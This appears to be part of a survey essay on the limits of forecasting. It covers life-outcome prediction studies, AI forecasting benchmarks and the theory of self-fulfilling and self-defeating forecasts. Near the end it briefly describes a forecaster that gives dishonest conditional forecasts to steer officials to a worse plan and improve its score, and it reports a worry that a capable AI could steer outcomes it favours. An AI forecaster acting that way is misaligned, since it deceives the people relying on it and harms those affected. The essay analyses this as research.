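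To find out why the predictions had failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children's grades had been far from the best team's prediction. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Here Y is a child's grade average, X is the recorded data about the child and f(X) is the prediction. The first part, irreducible error, is how much grades vary among children with identical recorded data. The second, learning error, is how far the prediction is from the average grade of those children.

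"Irreducible" here means irreducible with the data that the forecaster has. The interviews turned up three reasons why children with the same data might get different grades:

- **Later events.** A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable childhood, but after she turned nine her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle and eventually dropped out of school.
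- **Facts that the survey left out.** Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning. Her grade average was 3.75 out of 4, and the prediction was 3.04.
- **Facts that it recorded too coarsely.** Hennessey said that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In fact they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out. Her average was 1.25, and the prediction was 2.71.

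The families told these stories after the fact, so the stories can't prove what caused the grades. But they make it doubtful that the survey was missing only one or two key questions, because each child seemed to need a different one.

Adding questions reduces the irreducible error but can increase the learning error unless the number of people grows as well. Even if a researcher cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would have to estimate 500,500 effects, and the teams had grades for only 2,121 children.

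### More people, better models or better questions

Population registers allow a direct test of whether data on more people would improve predictions. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. One set of models used a survey, with training data that included known outcomes for just 987 people, and another used government records on about 4 million.

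The score, F1, combines the share of actual births that a model predicted with the share of its predicted births that happened. Out of a perfect score of 1, the best survey model scored 0.76 and the best register model 0.59. The gap was partly due to births being more common in the survey sample, but the survey model also did better when Sivak and colleagues tested both on the same people.

The register model improved very little after the first 100,000 cases, so the number of people was not the main obstacle. Two more advanced methods, a language model and another neural network, were both trained on people's life histories but scored slightly lower than a standard method based on decision trees.

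Asking people in the survey about their plans for having children made much more difference. A model that used only these plans scored 0.64. When Sivak and colleagues removed them from two of the leading models, performance dropped substantially, and the other survey answers did not make up for the loss. The registers also held some information that the survey lacked, since adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available.

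Other recent results give more reason to think that better models would help. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, took a language model trained on a large amount of general text and trained it further on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans. Given part of someone's history, it correctly predicted both the next recorded event and the age at which it happened in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional model. The language model presumably did better because its general text contained information about how lives usually go, whereas the conventional models were trained only on the survey records.

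Nearly all of the gain was in timing. When only the type of event counted, the language model was right 61.6% of the time and the best conventional model 58.2%. Some of these events are easy to foresee, such as the end of military service for someone who has just begun it. When Liu and colleagues had the model predict when a particular future event would happen, it was off by 4.2 years on average.

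Language models can also extract information that a questionnaire would miss. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments did. The result may not apply to people who grew up in other times or places.

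When many methods give the same poor predictions from the same data, the most likely explanation is that the data lack the necessary information. That information might not exist yet, as with an accident that happens years later, or it might exist but be unrecorded, as with Lola's neighbour. The failures of the 160 teams therefore do not show that lives are unpredictable.

### What a much better forecaster could gain

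Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error in predicting births comes from chance. They simulated people who all had clear and unchanging plans. In the simulation, couples who wanted a child tried every month, but luck determined when they conceived and whether the pregnancy lasted. Contraceptive failure caused between 1% and 17% of births. A forecaster who knew everyone's age, partnership and plans would still make mistakes, which gives a ceiling to compare with the actual scores:

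| Outcome | Measure | Best forecast | Simulated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing of tweets | R² | 0.42–0.48 | 0.60–0.93 |
| Births, from the survey | F1 | 0.76 | 0.86–0.94 |
| Births, from registers | F1 | 0.59 | 0.88–0.96 |

The best survey model missed 34 of every 100 people who had a child. A forecaster at the ceiling of predictability would miss between 1 and 17. A superhuman forecaster with much better data might therefore avoid at least half of these misses, and possibly nearly all.

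The true ceiling could be higher than this if better medical data revealed which couples will conceive quickly, because a forecaster could then predict some of what the simulation treats as luck. But Sivak and colleagues expect that some of the necessary data, such as events inside individual cells, will probably never be available. The ceiling could also be lower, because their simulation leaves out most of the ways that plans go wrong. People change their minds, lose their jobs and separate from their partners, all of which make births harder to predict.

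For most other social outcomes, including grades and GDP, none of these studies estimates a ceiling. A better forecaster would probably gain most where someone already knows the relevant facts, as people know their own plans. The proliferation specialists had an advantage of this kind, and a system that knew every subject as well as they knew theirs might predict many other slow-moving questions with similar skill. It would probably gain much less when predicting before a song's release whether it will be a hit, because the song's success depends on which listeners happen to hear it first.

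Bella's case falls between these. If an illness killed her father, a forecaster with his medical records might have seen a raised risk when she was nine. If he died in a road accident, a few seconds' difference in someone's journey could have prevented it, and records from years earlier would have been little help in predicting it. A forecaster that kept collecting data could have lowered its forecast of her grades after he died, but the new forecast would have had a shorter lead time.

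## How far AI forecasters reach today

AI systems now forecast public events, such as elections, interest-rate decisions and company results, about as accurately as the best human forecasters. Most of these systems are general-purpose language models inside a program that searches for news, breaks a question into parts and combines several estimates. Nearly all of the evidence comes from questions that resolved within weeks or months, so it is a much better measure of short-range accuracy than of how far ahead these systems can forecast.

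### ForecastBench

The best-known test is ForecastBench, an ongoing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *ForecastBench* (2024) reported the first results, in which expert human forecasters did better than the best language model. Each round has 500 questions about events that have not yet happened, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and conflict statistics. The other half are "market" questions, which come from platforms where people bet on events or give probabilities for them.

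The human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, who answered one round of questions in July 2024. The AI systems answered later questions, which may have been easier or harder, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. A forecaster with an adjusted score of zero was as accurate as the market price, and one with a negative score was more accurate.

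*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recalculated these scores from the published data. On the 57 market questions from the 2024 round that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, a skill of 17% relative to the market price.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had overall scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14–16%.

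Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions alone, with an adjusted score of −0.022 to their −0.017 in Dominus's analysis. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. The institute thinks the overall results fit parity better than an AI lead because the margins of error overlap so much.

### The dispute over the human baseline

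Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the human scores come from a single exercise two years earlier, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and in earlier trials teams consistently beat individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human data age. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December.

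On market questions, the age of the baseline may matter less than it seems, because the scoring compares both people and AI with the market price at the time. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, the AI systems had the harder task. The small human sample is a more serious weakness, because with only 57 questions, the superforecasters' true advantage over the market could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice what Dominus measured.

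Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. ForecastBench gives every forecaster a recent market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the institute's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, less than the 70.9 they would have scored by submitting the price itself.

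Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did clearly better once he allowed for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both had seen the market price, but both scored about five points more than they would have by copying it, so copying alone does not explain their results. There was little room to improve on the market, since about half of the market questions were priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

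### Professionals against bots

FutureEval, a series of tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, avoids the worst of these problems. Ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems, or bots, during the same season, and the bots cannot see their forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and combines their forecasts into a team forecast, usually by taking the median. It combines the professionals' forecasts in the same way. In spring 2026 the two teams answered the same 99 questions, on topics such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter.

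Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero means that the teams did equally well:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scale is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points is roughly the difference between assigning the actual outcome a probability of 70% and assigning it 57%, while a gap of 0.26 points is the difference between 70% and 69.8%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer gap 93.5% of the time.

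In July, Good Judgment cited the Metaculus professionals' large lead as evidence against parity. Nearly all of that lead disappeared over the two sets of results published since then. But some people may still be better than any single bot. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places in the summer, down from the top nine in the spring.

Bots also do well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with the public. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that a bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring Cup. In late August, with the summer Cup still under way, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches. Models without much specialised software did worse. In the spring Cup, a simple bot that Metaculus built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came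 33rd of the 54 forecasters who answered most of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

### Longer lead times

There is almost no evidence yet about how well AI systems forecast real events years ahead. ForecastBench collects forecasts on dataset questions about dates from seven days to ten years ahead, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). But it began in 2024, so nobody can score its first ten-year forecasts until 2034. Tetlock's 25-year forecasts by human specialists have no AI counterpart.

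*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy at different times before an event resolved, using questions from prediction markets. Well before the outcome, some models beat the market, but the market did better as the outcome approached because the models were slower to take in new information. This shows that an AI's advantage can grow with lead time, but only over the short life of a typical market question.

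Simulated worlds allow much longer tests. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. They stopped each game at turn 60, gave language models a detailed report on it and asked yes-or-no questions about the next 210 turns. The average Brier score of nine models was:

| Turns ahead | Brier score |
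|---|---|
| 30 | 0.205 |
| 150 | 0.287 |
| 210 | 0.264 |

Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so at 150 turns the models did worse on average than a forecaster who knew nothing about the game. The best model, GPT-5.1, averaged 0.220 over all lead times, 12% better than that baseline. The models answered questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly, so they had understood the reports. The nine models are about a year old, and newer ones may well forecast further ahead.

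But more intelligence does not necessarily help at long range. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to give a range of possible values for quantities such as how much gold a civilisation would have, and scored the whole range. They ranked 28 models by general capability and by forecast accuracy. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that the more capable model always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse. The correlation was 0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead.

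The more capable models were better at spotting rapid growth and more willing to assume that it would continue. When a war or some other shock ended the growth, the top of their range was much too high. Merrill and colleagues tested this explanation with simulated epidemics, in which cases grew exponentially until a health measure cut transmission. The more capable models again did worse, but they did better when the growth before the drop was steady instead of exponential.

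The pattern also appeared in real data. For measles outbreaks in American states between 1928 and 1962, the correlation fell from 0.64 two weeks ahead to −0.41 twenty weeks ahead. The models had only the numbers to work with, and adding that these described a communicable disease nearly removed the effect at twenty weeks. This kind of context did not always help. One model's response on Brazilian prices in the 1980s included the possibility that a currency reform might end the inflation, but its forecast still followed the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

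Yes-or-no questions can hide this problem. When Merrill and colleagues used such questions about the same games, the more capable models scored better, because a forecast that a value will pass some threshold gets the same penalty whether the value falls just short or short by a factor of a million. Most questions on ForecastBench and FutureEval are yes-or-no, so a model could do well on both and still be badly wrong about extreme outcomes.

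### Forecasting the effects of an act

To know whether its own act will cause harm, an agent needs a conditional forecast for each option. Ordinary forecasting tests do not cover this skill. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still worse than the top superforecasters at conditional questions, and expected a better measurement within months.

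Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show the effect of an act. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad this year, and the opposition wins the election 75% of the time in a bad economy and 25% of the time in a good one. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 60% chance of staying bad next year, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. The accurate conditional forecast of a bad economy next year is then 50% if the opposition wins and 30% if it loses. These forecasts differ because an opposition win makes it more likely that the economy was already bad, not because the election affects the economy.

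A *causal forecast* predicts what would happen if someone caused the event, with everything else at that moment unchanged. In the example, a forecaster can make one by comparing elections held in the same economic conditions. Real cases may involve dozens of such conditions, and Alexander points out that an AI could work through far more combinations of them than a person could. But the AI would still have to identify which conditions matter, and nobody has measured how well this method works on real events.

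Causal forecasts are difficult to score because, when a government adopts a policy, for example, nobody sees what would have happened without it. In a game, researchers can see both outcomes. Lee and colleagues copied saved Freeciv games, changed one thing, such as turning a civilisation into a republic or giving it 500 gold, and let each copy continue. All nine models forecast the altered games better, on average, when told about the change, with Brier scores improving by 0.013 to 0.062.

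When Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, its score stayed almost the same, at 0.165 compared with 0.169. When the condition was a real change, that the civilisation had become a republic, its score worsened to 0.360. The model was clearly responding to the change and not just to the word "if", but it was far from predicting the effects correctly. These were small pilot tests. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, so real people's reactions may be harder to foresee.

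### Failed forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have had particular trouble predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. His example is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

A single surprise proves little, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. A series of errors in the same direction is stronger evidence of a problem, although Alexander notes that some experts doubt there is one. Forecasts about AI forecasting followed the same pattern. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030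 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI systems had roughly matched the benchmark by July 2026.

People who simply extended the trend did better. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalls that they had long predicted AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found a similar pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's detailed 2021 forecast. Kokotajlo was mostly right about the technology, including the rise of chatbots and AI agents, but mostly wrong about politics and culture. For instance, he wrongly expected the internet to split into separate ideological networks.

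Following the trend would have worked for AI, but it led the more capable models to make wrong forecasts about measles and inflation. A forecaster has to judge whether growth will continue, and in a new situation there may be no similar cases to show how often it does. This is a particular problem for long-range forecasts, because the further ahead the date, the more likely something unprecedented will have happened by then.

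### A ceiling or a point on the way up

AI systems may have matched the best human forecasters because both are close to the limit of how accurately anyone could forecast these questions, or they may be passing the human level on the way to much better forecasts.

The difficulty of beating the market fits the first explanation. So does a Financial Times test, described by Good Judgment, in which an AI system forecast American interest-rate decisions. The system only matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. But Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, so the AI may not have reached the limit for them.

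The speed of the improvement fits the second explanation better. The bots' deficit against the professionals fell from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year, and there is no obvious reason for progress to stop there. De Neufville thinks that AI forecasters can do a week of his research in half an hour, and that they still have flaws that should be easy to fix, such as trouble reading some web pages. One company founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. That would be striking evidence that AI can beat market prices, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to report their results.

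The existing scores cannot settle the matter, partly because chance has such a large effect on them. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster gives it a probability f, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

No forecaster can remove the first term, and the second is the forecaster's own error. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. The expected difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions of this kind, and FutureEval's spring comparison had 99 questions.

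Researchers could measure the first term directly in a simulated world. Lee and colleagues suggest running the same game many times from the same starting point with different random events, to see how often each outcome occurs. If the best forecasts already matched those frequencies, better reasoning could not improve them without more information about the starting point. If forecasts of real events had reached a ceiling, scores would stop improving even as the underlying models became more capable, and the best people and the best systems would score about the same on questions whose outcomes were still uncertain. If AI is only passing the human level, its lead should grow on those same questions, and it should start to beat market prices clearly.

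Comparing accuracy at different lead times would be the most useful test of foresight. A system that only matched people one month ahead might still be far better a year ahead, if its accuracy declined more slowly. Researchers would need to give people and AI systems the same questions at several lead times and see when each stopped beating the baseline. They would also need questions on which people still had more to learn, which may not be the case for the many market questions priced near 0% or 100%.

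## Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible. Many of his contemporaries hoped at the time that new statistical methods would let them predict the course of the economy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his reason, which was that any forecast published with enough authority and reach would lead people, such as investors, to act differently, changing the outcome and making the forecast wrong. Morgenstern thought that this set the social world apart from the natural one, where a weather forecast does not alter the storm.

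A *self-altering forecast* is one whose publication or use makes it more or less likely to come true. If a navigation service predicts that a route will be clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that comes true because people act on it, as in a bank run.

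Even a forecaster that knew everything about an economy could be wrong once it published a forecast, because people would react to the forecast. The problem might be worse for a superhuman forecaster, because more people would act on its forecasts.

### Allowing for the forecast's own effect

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, responded to Morgenstern by proving that a published forecast can be correct even though it changes the outcome, if the forecaster allows for the change. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices and Simon about elections.

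Suppose a candidate will get 58% of the vote if nobody publishes a forecast. A forecast of an easy win makes some of her supporters stay at home, so she loses 0.3 percentage points for each point above 50% that a pollster announces. A forecast of defeat brings out extra supporters at the same rate. If P is the share that the pollster announces and R(P) is the share that she then gets,

R(P) = 0.58 − 0.3(P − 0.5)

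A pollster who announces 58% will be wrong, because the candidate will then get 55.6%. Announcing 55.6% would also be wrong, because the closer race would bring some supporters back and the candidate would get 56.3%. To find a forecast that stays correct after it is published, the pollster sets R(P), the candidate's result when P is announced, equal to P. Solving for P gives 0.73/1.3, or about 0.562, so if the pollster announces 56.2%, the candidate will get 56.2%. A forecast that comes true once people have reacted to it is called a *fixed point*.

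The 1954 proofs show that a fixed point exists whenever R is continuous and bounded. Continuous means that a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and bounded means that the outcome stays within a fixed range, such as 0% to 100%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that when the forecast is a single number, the proof can be drawn as a graph. The graph is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, so the two are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve for R starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, because the outcome can't be less than 0%, and ends on or below it at the right edge, because the outcome can't be more than 100%. Since R is continuous, the curve has no breaks, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, which is a fixed point.

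The forecaster can find this point by solving the equation, without publishing one wrong forecast after another. In the example, the corrections from 58% to 55.6% to 56.3% approach the answer only because the voters react mildly. If the candidate lost 1.5 points for each announced point above 50%, and gained 1.5 for each point below, the corrections would swing further each time, from 58% to 46% to 64% to 37%. Solving the equation would still give a correct forecast, 53.2%.

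### When no announced forecast is correct

Reactions are not always continuous. Suppose the candidate's party sends volunteers to help her only if the published forecast puts her below 50%. She gets 54% with the volunteers and 47% without them. No forecast is correct, because any forecast below 50% leads to 54% and any other forecast leads to 47%. The smallest possible error is three points, which the pollster gets by forecasting 50%.

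*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example about Covid, in which any forecast announced will be wrong. If the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, officials impose social distancing, which prevents the outbreak. If it is 50% or lower, they do nothing and the outbreak happens.

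Both examples depend on a sharp threshold, and a little uncertainty about the threshold would make a correct forecast possible. Suppose the chance that officials act rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 40% to 100% at a forecast of 60%. A forecast of 50% then gives a 50% chance of social distancing, and so a 50% chance of an outbreak, as forecast.

The cosmologist John Barrow raised a more basic objection to Simon's proof. In a 1998 letter to Times Higher Education, he wrote that the theorem behind it can't be applied to choices. A voter picks one candidate or another, with nothing in between, so an election result always moves in jumps. Barrow was replying to a reviewer, Steven Durlauf, who thought that this objection "completely misses the point". Other critics have called the proof redundant, because experience had already shown that published election forecasts can come true. They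 have also doubted that mathematics alone can establish what is possible in the world.

The size of the jumps matters more than whether there are any. If a million people vote, and each would change their mind at a slightly different forecast, the result moves in steps of one millionth of the vote, so some forecast will be correct to within that amount. Large jumps can occur when many people react at the same threshold, or when one decision affects many people, as the party's decision about volunteers does. Whether real reactions produce large jumps is an empirical question, and the critics are right that a theorem can't answer it.

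### Knowing how people will react

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know R, which includes how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose the candidate's supporters react only half as strongly as the pollster assumes, because half of them ignore polls. The correct forecast is then 57.0%, but the pollster announces 56.2% and the candidate gets 57.1%, an error of 0.9 points.

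Such a mistake can matter much more when people want to do what others are doing. Palacio-Vera calls these people "trackers" and gives the example of depositors in a bank run. He contrasts them with "hermits", such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, who do the opposite of what they expect others to do. In his model, people revise expectations that turn out to be wrong. If a good share of them are hermits, their reactions push the outcome back toward a single stable value. A forecaster who could predict that value privately can also predict it publicly, even without knowing how much people will believe the forecast.

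If nearly everyone is a tracker, the outcome depends on what people expect, and the main obstacle to an accurate forecast is getting people to believe it. When everyone believes the forecaster, a published forecast can come true because people act on it, even if nobody could have predicted the outcome had the forecast been kept private.

Researchers often don't know how strong these reactions are, or even their direction. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* describes a continuing dispute about whether the early leader in an election usually gains further support (a bandwagon effect) or loses some (an underdog effect). The answer may depend on the country and the kind of election. A pollster who doesn't know the direction of the effect can't correct for it. A better forecaster might work it out from past forecasts and results, so this part of the problem comes from ignorance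 rather than a fixed limit.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled an economy whose members trade under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. More knowledge might not solve this problem. A superhuman forecaster would presumably want to use as much data as it could, so the problem threatens it more than a forecaster with a single indicator. But Jordan proved only that a correct forecast may not exist, and did not establish how often that happens. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that in most cases a self-defeating public prediction has at least one correct alternative.

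### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

The proofs from 1954 show that correct forecasts exist but give no practical way to find them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) provides a practical method that works even when reactions to a forecast are not continuous. The paper changes the problem by letting the forecaster choose at random between several forecasts and by requiring only that its forecasts pass a chosen list of tests.

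Each test c gives every case a weight between −1 and 1, which can depend on x, the facts that the forecaster knew, and on p, the forecast. If y is the outcome, coded 1 or 0, the forecaster passes when the weighted average error is close to zero:

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

A test that gives every case a weight of 1 checks only whether the average forecast matches how often the event happens. A test that gives weight only to forecasts near 70% checks calibration at that level, and another could check calibration among women or people over 60.

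One method that Perdomo uses, an existing algorithm called K29, works as follows:

1. The forecaster considers a possible forecast and looks at its errors in past cases, giving more weight to similar cases and similar forecasts.
2. If its past forecasts there were too low on balance, it considers a higher number. If they were too high, it considers a lower one.
3. It announces a number at which the errors balance, or in some cases 0% or 100%.
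4. It sees the outcome, adds it to the record and moves on to the next case.
5. After many rounds, it stops learning. For each new case, it picks one of its past rounds at random and uses the forecasting rule from that round.

The forecaster learns from what happens after each forecast, without needing to know R, and the weighted errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. For ten tests, Perdomo's formula guarantees a 95% chance that all the weighted errors are below 0.05 after about 61,000 published forecasts. Fewer might be enough in practice, but people also have to keep reacting in the same way throughout. A school system that predicts which pupils will graduate could collect that many outcomes, but someone who forecasts wars 25 years ahead could not.

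A forecast can also pass the tests without being informative. Perdomo's example is an event whose chance is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below when it is higher, so no single forecast is correct. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin and announces either 50% or 50.1%. The event happens 51% of the time after the first announcement and 49.1% of the time after the second. On average it happens 50.05% of the time, which is also the average forecast. The errors cancel out, so a test that gives nearly equal forecasts nearly equal weights can't detect them.

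This forecaster has a Brier score of about 0.25. That is no better than saying 50% every time, so its forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens. If it had announced 0% every time, the event would have happened only 1% of the time, giving a much better score of 0.01. Announcing 100% every time would have given the same score, because the event would have happened 99% of the time.

### When the forecaster can pick the outcome

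A simpler case is an event whose chance equals whatever the forecaster announces, so that R(P) = P for every P. If depositors at a group of banks reacted this way, announcing a 10% chance of failure for each bank would cause one in ten to fail, and announcing 90% would cause nine in ten to fail. Every possible forecast would be perfectly calibrated, and nothing about the banks would make one forecast more correct than another, so the forecaster would in effect pick how many banks fail.

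Accuracy scores push the forecaster toward certain choices. The expected Brier score, for a true chance p and a forecast f, is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², and a forecaster can normally reduce only the second term. Here that term is always zero and the forecaster controls the first:

| Announced chance of failure | Share of banks that fail | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
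| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

A system trained to get the lowest possible score would announce either 0% or 100%. The score is the same whether every bank survives or every bank fails.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways for a forecaster to predict well. It can *learn*, by fitting its forecasts better to the world as it is, or *steer*, by pushing the world toward a state that is easier to predict. A bank may steer without meaning to. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to customers whom its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default.

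Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish two goals for a model whose use changes the world. A *stable* model is the best one for the world its own use produces. An *optimal* model has the lowest error when each possible model is judged in the world it would produce. If people's reactions are smooth enough, engineers can usually reach a stable model by repeatedly retraining on new data. Finding the optimal model is harder because they have to know how people would react to forecasts that no one has issued. In Perdomo's example, the coin-tossing forecaster is stable, and a forecaster that always announces 0% is optimal.

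Neither goal is the same as a good result for the people concerned. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so they can give those students extra help. If the help works, the students graduate and the forecasts look wrong.

When a forecast affects the outcome, two or three different forecasts may each be correct. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. A confident answer brings in money and effort, and a bleak one drives them away. In his example, forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct if the AI announced them. The 80% forecast is unstable, because if the AI announced a slightly different number and repeatedly corrected it, the forecast would move to 10% or 90%. The founder's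 question does not determine which of the three the AI should give. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use this freedom to bring about outcomes it favours, such as ones that are easy to predict.

### Forecasting each option separately

A forecaster can often avoid the problem by making the forecast conditional. In the Covid example, they can announce that there will be few cases if officials impose social distancing and many if they don't. This remains true whatever the officials do after reading it. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct forecast is guaranteed if the announcement affects the outcome only through the forecast's stated condition, which here is official policy. If the announcement also frightened people into staying at home, a forecast conditional only on policy could again alter its own outcome.

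Nobody can check a conditional forecast for an option that wasn't chosen, and a dishonest forecaster can exploit this. Suppose officials will pick whichever of two plans has the lower forecast chance of an outbreak. The true chances are 30% under plan A and 95% under plan B. An honest forecaster gets plan A adopted and has an expected Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). A dishonest one says an outbreak is certain under plan A and gives the true 95% for plan B. The officials then adopt plan B, and the forecaster's expected score improves to about 0.05.

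Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules generally fail when forecasts affect events, even where a correct forecast exists. One of their remedies rewards the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the officials, and adds a suitably scaled reward for accuracy. The forecaster above would then lose reward by getting plan B adopted. But this gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, which people who want an AI that only predicts are trying to avoid.

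### The defied forecast

The hardest case for an announced forecast is an individual who hears it and does the opposite. A contrary person orders coffee if told she will order tea, and tea if told she will order coffee. Defying a forecast in this way doesn't require free will, since a lamp could do it with a simple circuit that switches it on when a forecaster announces "off" and off when the forecaster announces "on". Anyone who knows what the forecaster will announce can predict what the lamp will do. Whether free will makes people's choices unpredictable is a separate question.

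Grunberg discusses another mechanical case, which the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum used to argue that self-altering predictions also occur in the natural sciences. An automatic fire-control system works entirely by natural laws, but when it predicts that a missile will miss its target, it can use that prediction to correct the missile's course and make it hit.

Announcing a probability helps only if the person's reaction changes gradually with the number announced. Suppose the friend's chance of ordering coffee equals the announced chance of tea, so that she defies confident forecasts more often. Then a forecast of 50% is correct. If she instead orders coffee whenever the forecast favours tea, and tea otherwise, no announced probability is correct.

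A secret forecast avoids this problem. The forecaster can write "coffee", seal it in an envelope and open it after the friend has ordered. It can also tell someone else, or tell the friend that she will order a different drink from whichever one it names. That conditional forecast is correct, and hearing it does not help her defy it. Correctly telling someone what they will do is therefore much harder than knowing it.

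The forecast has to stay secret even if the friend tries to work it out, because if she succeeds, she can defy it without opening the envelope. People may also react to knowing that someone has made a forecast about them, even if they never learn what it is.

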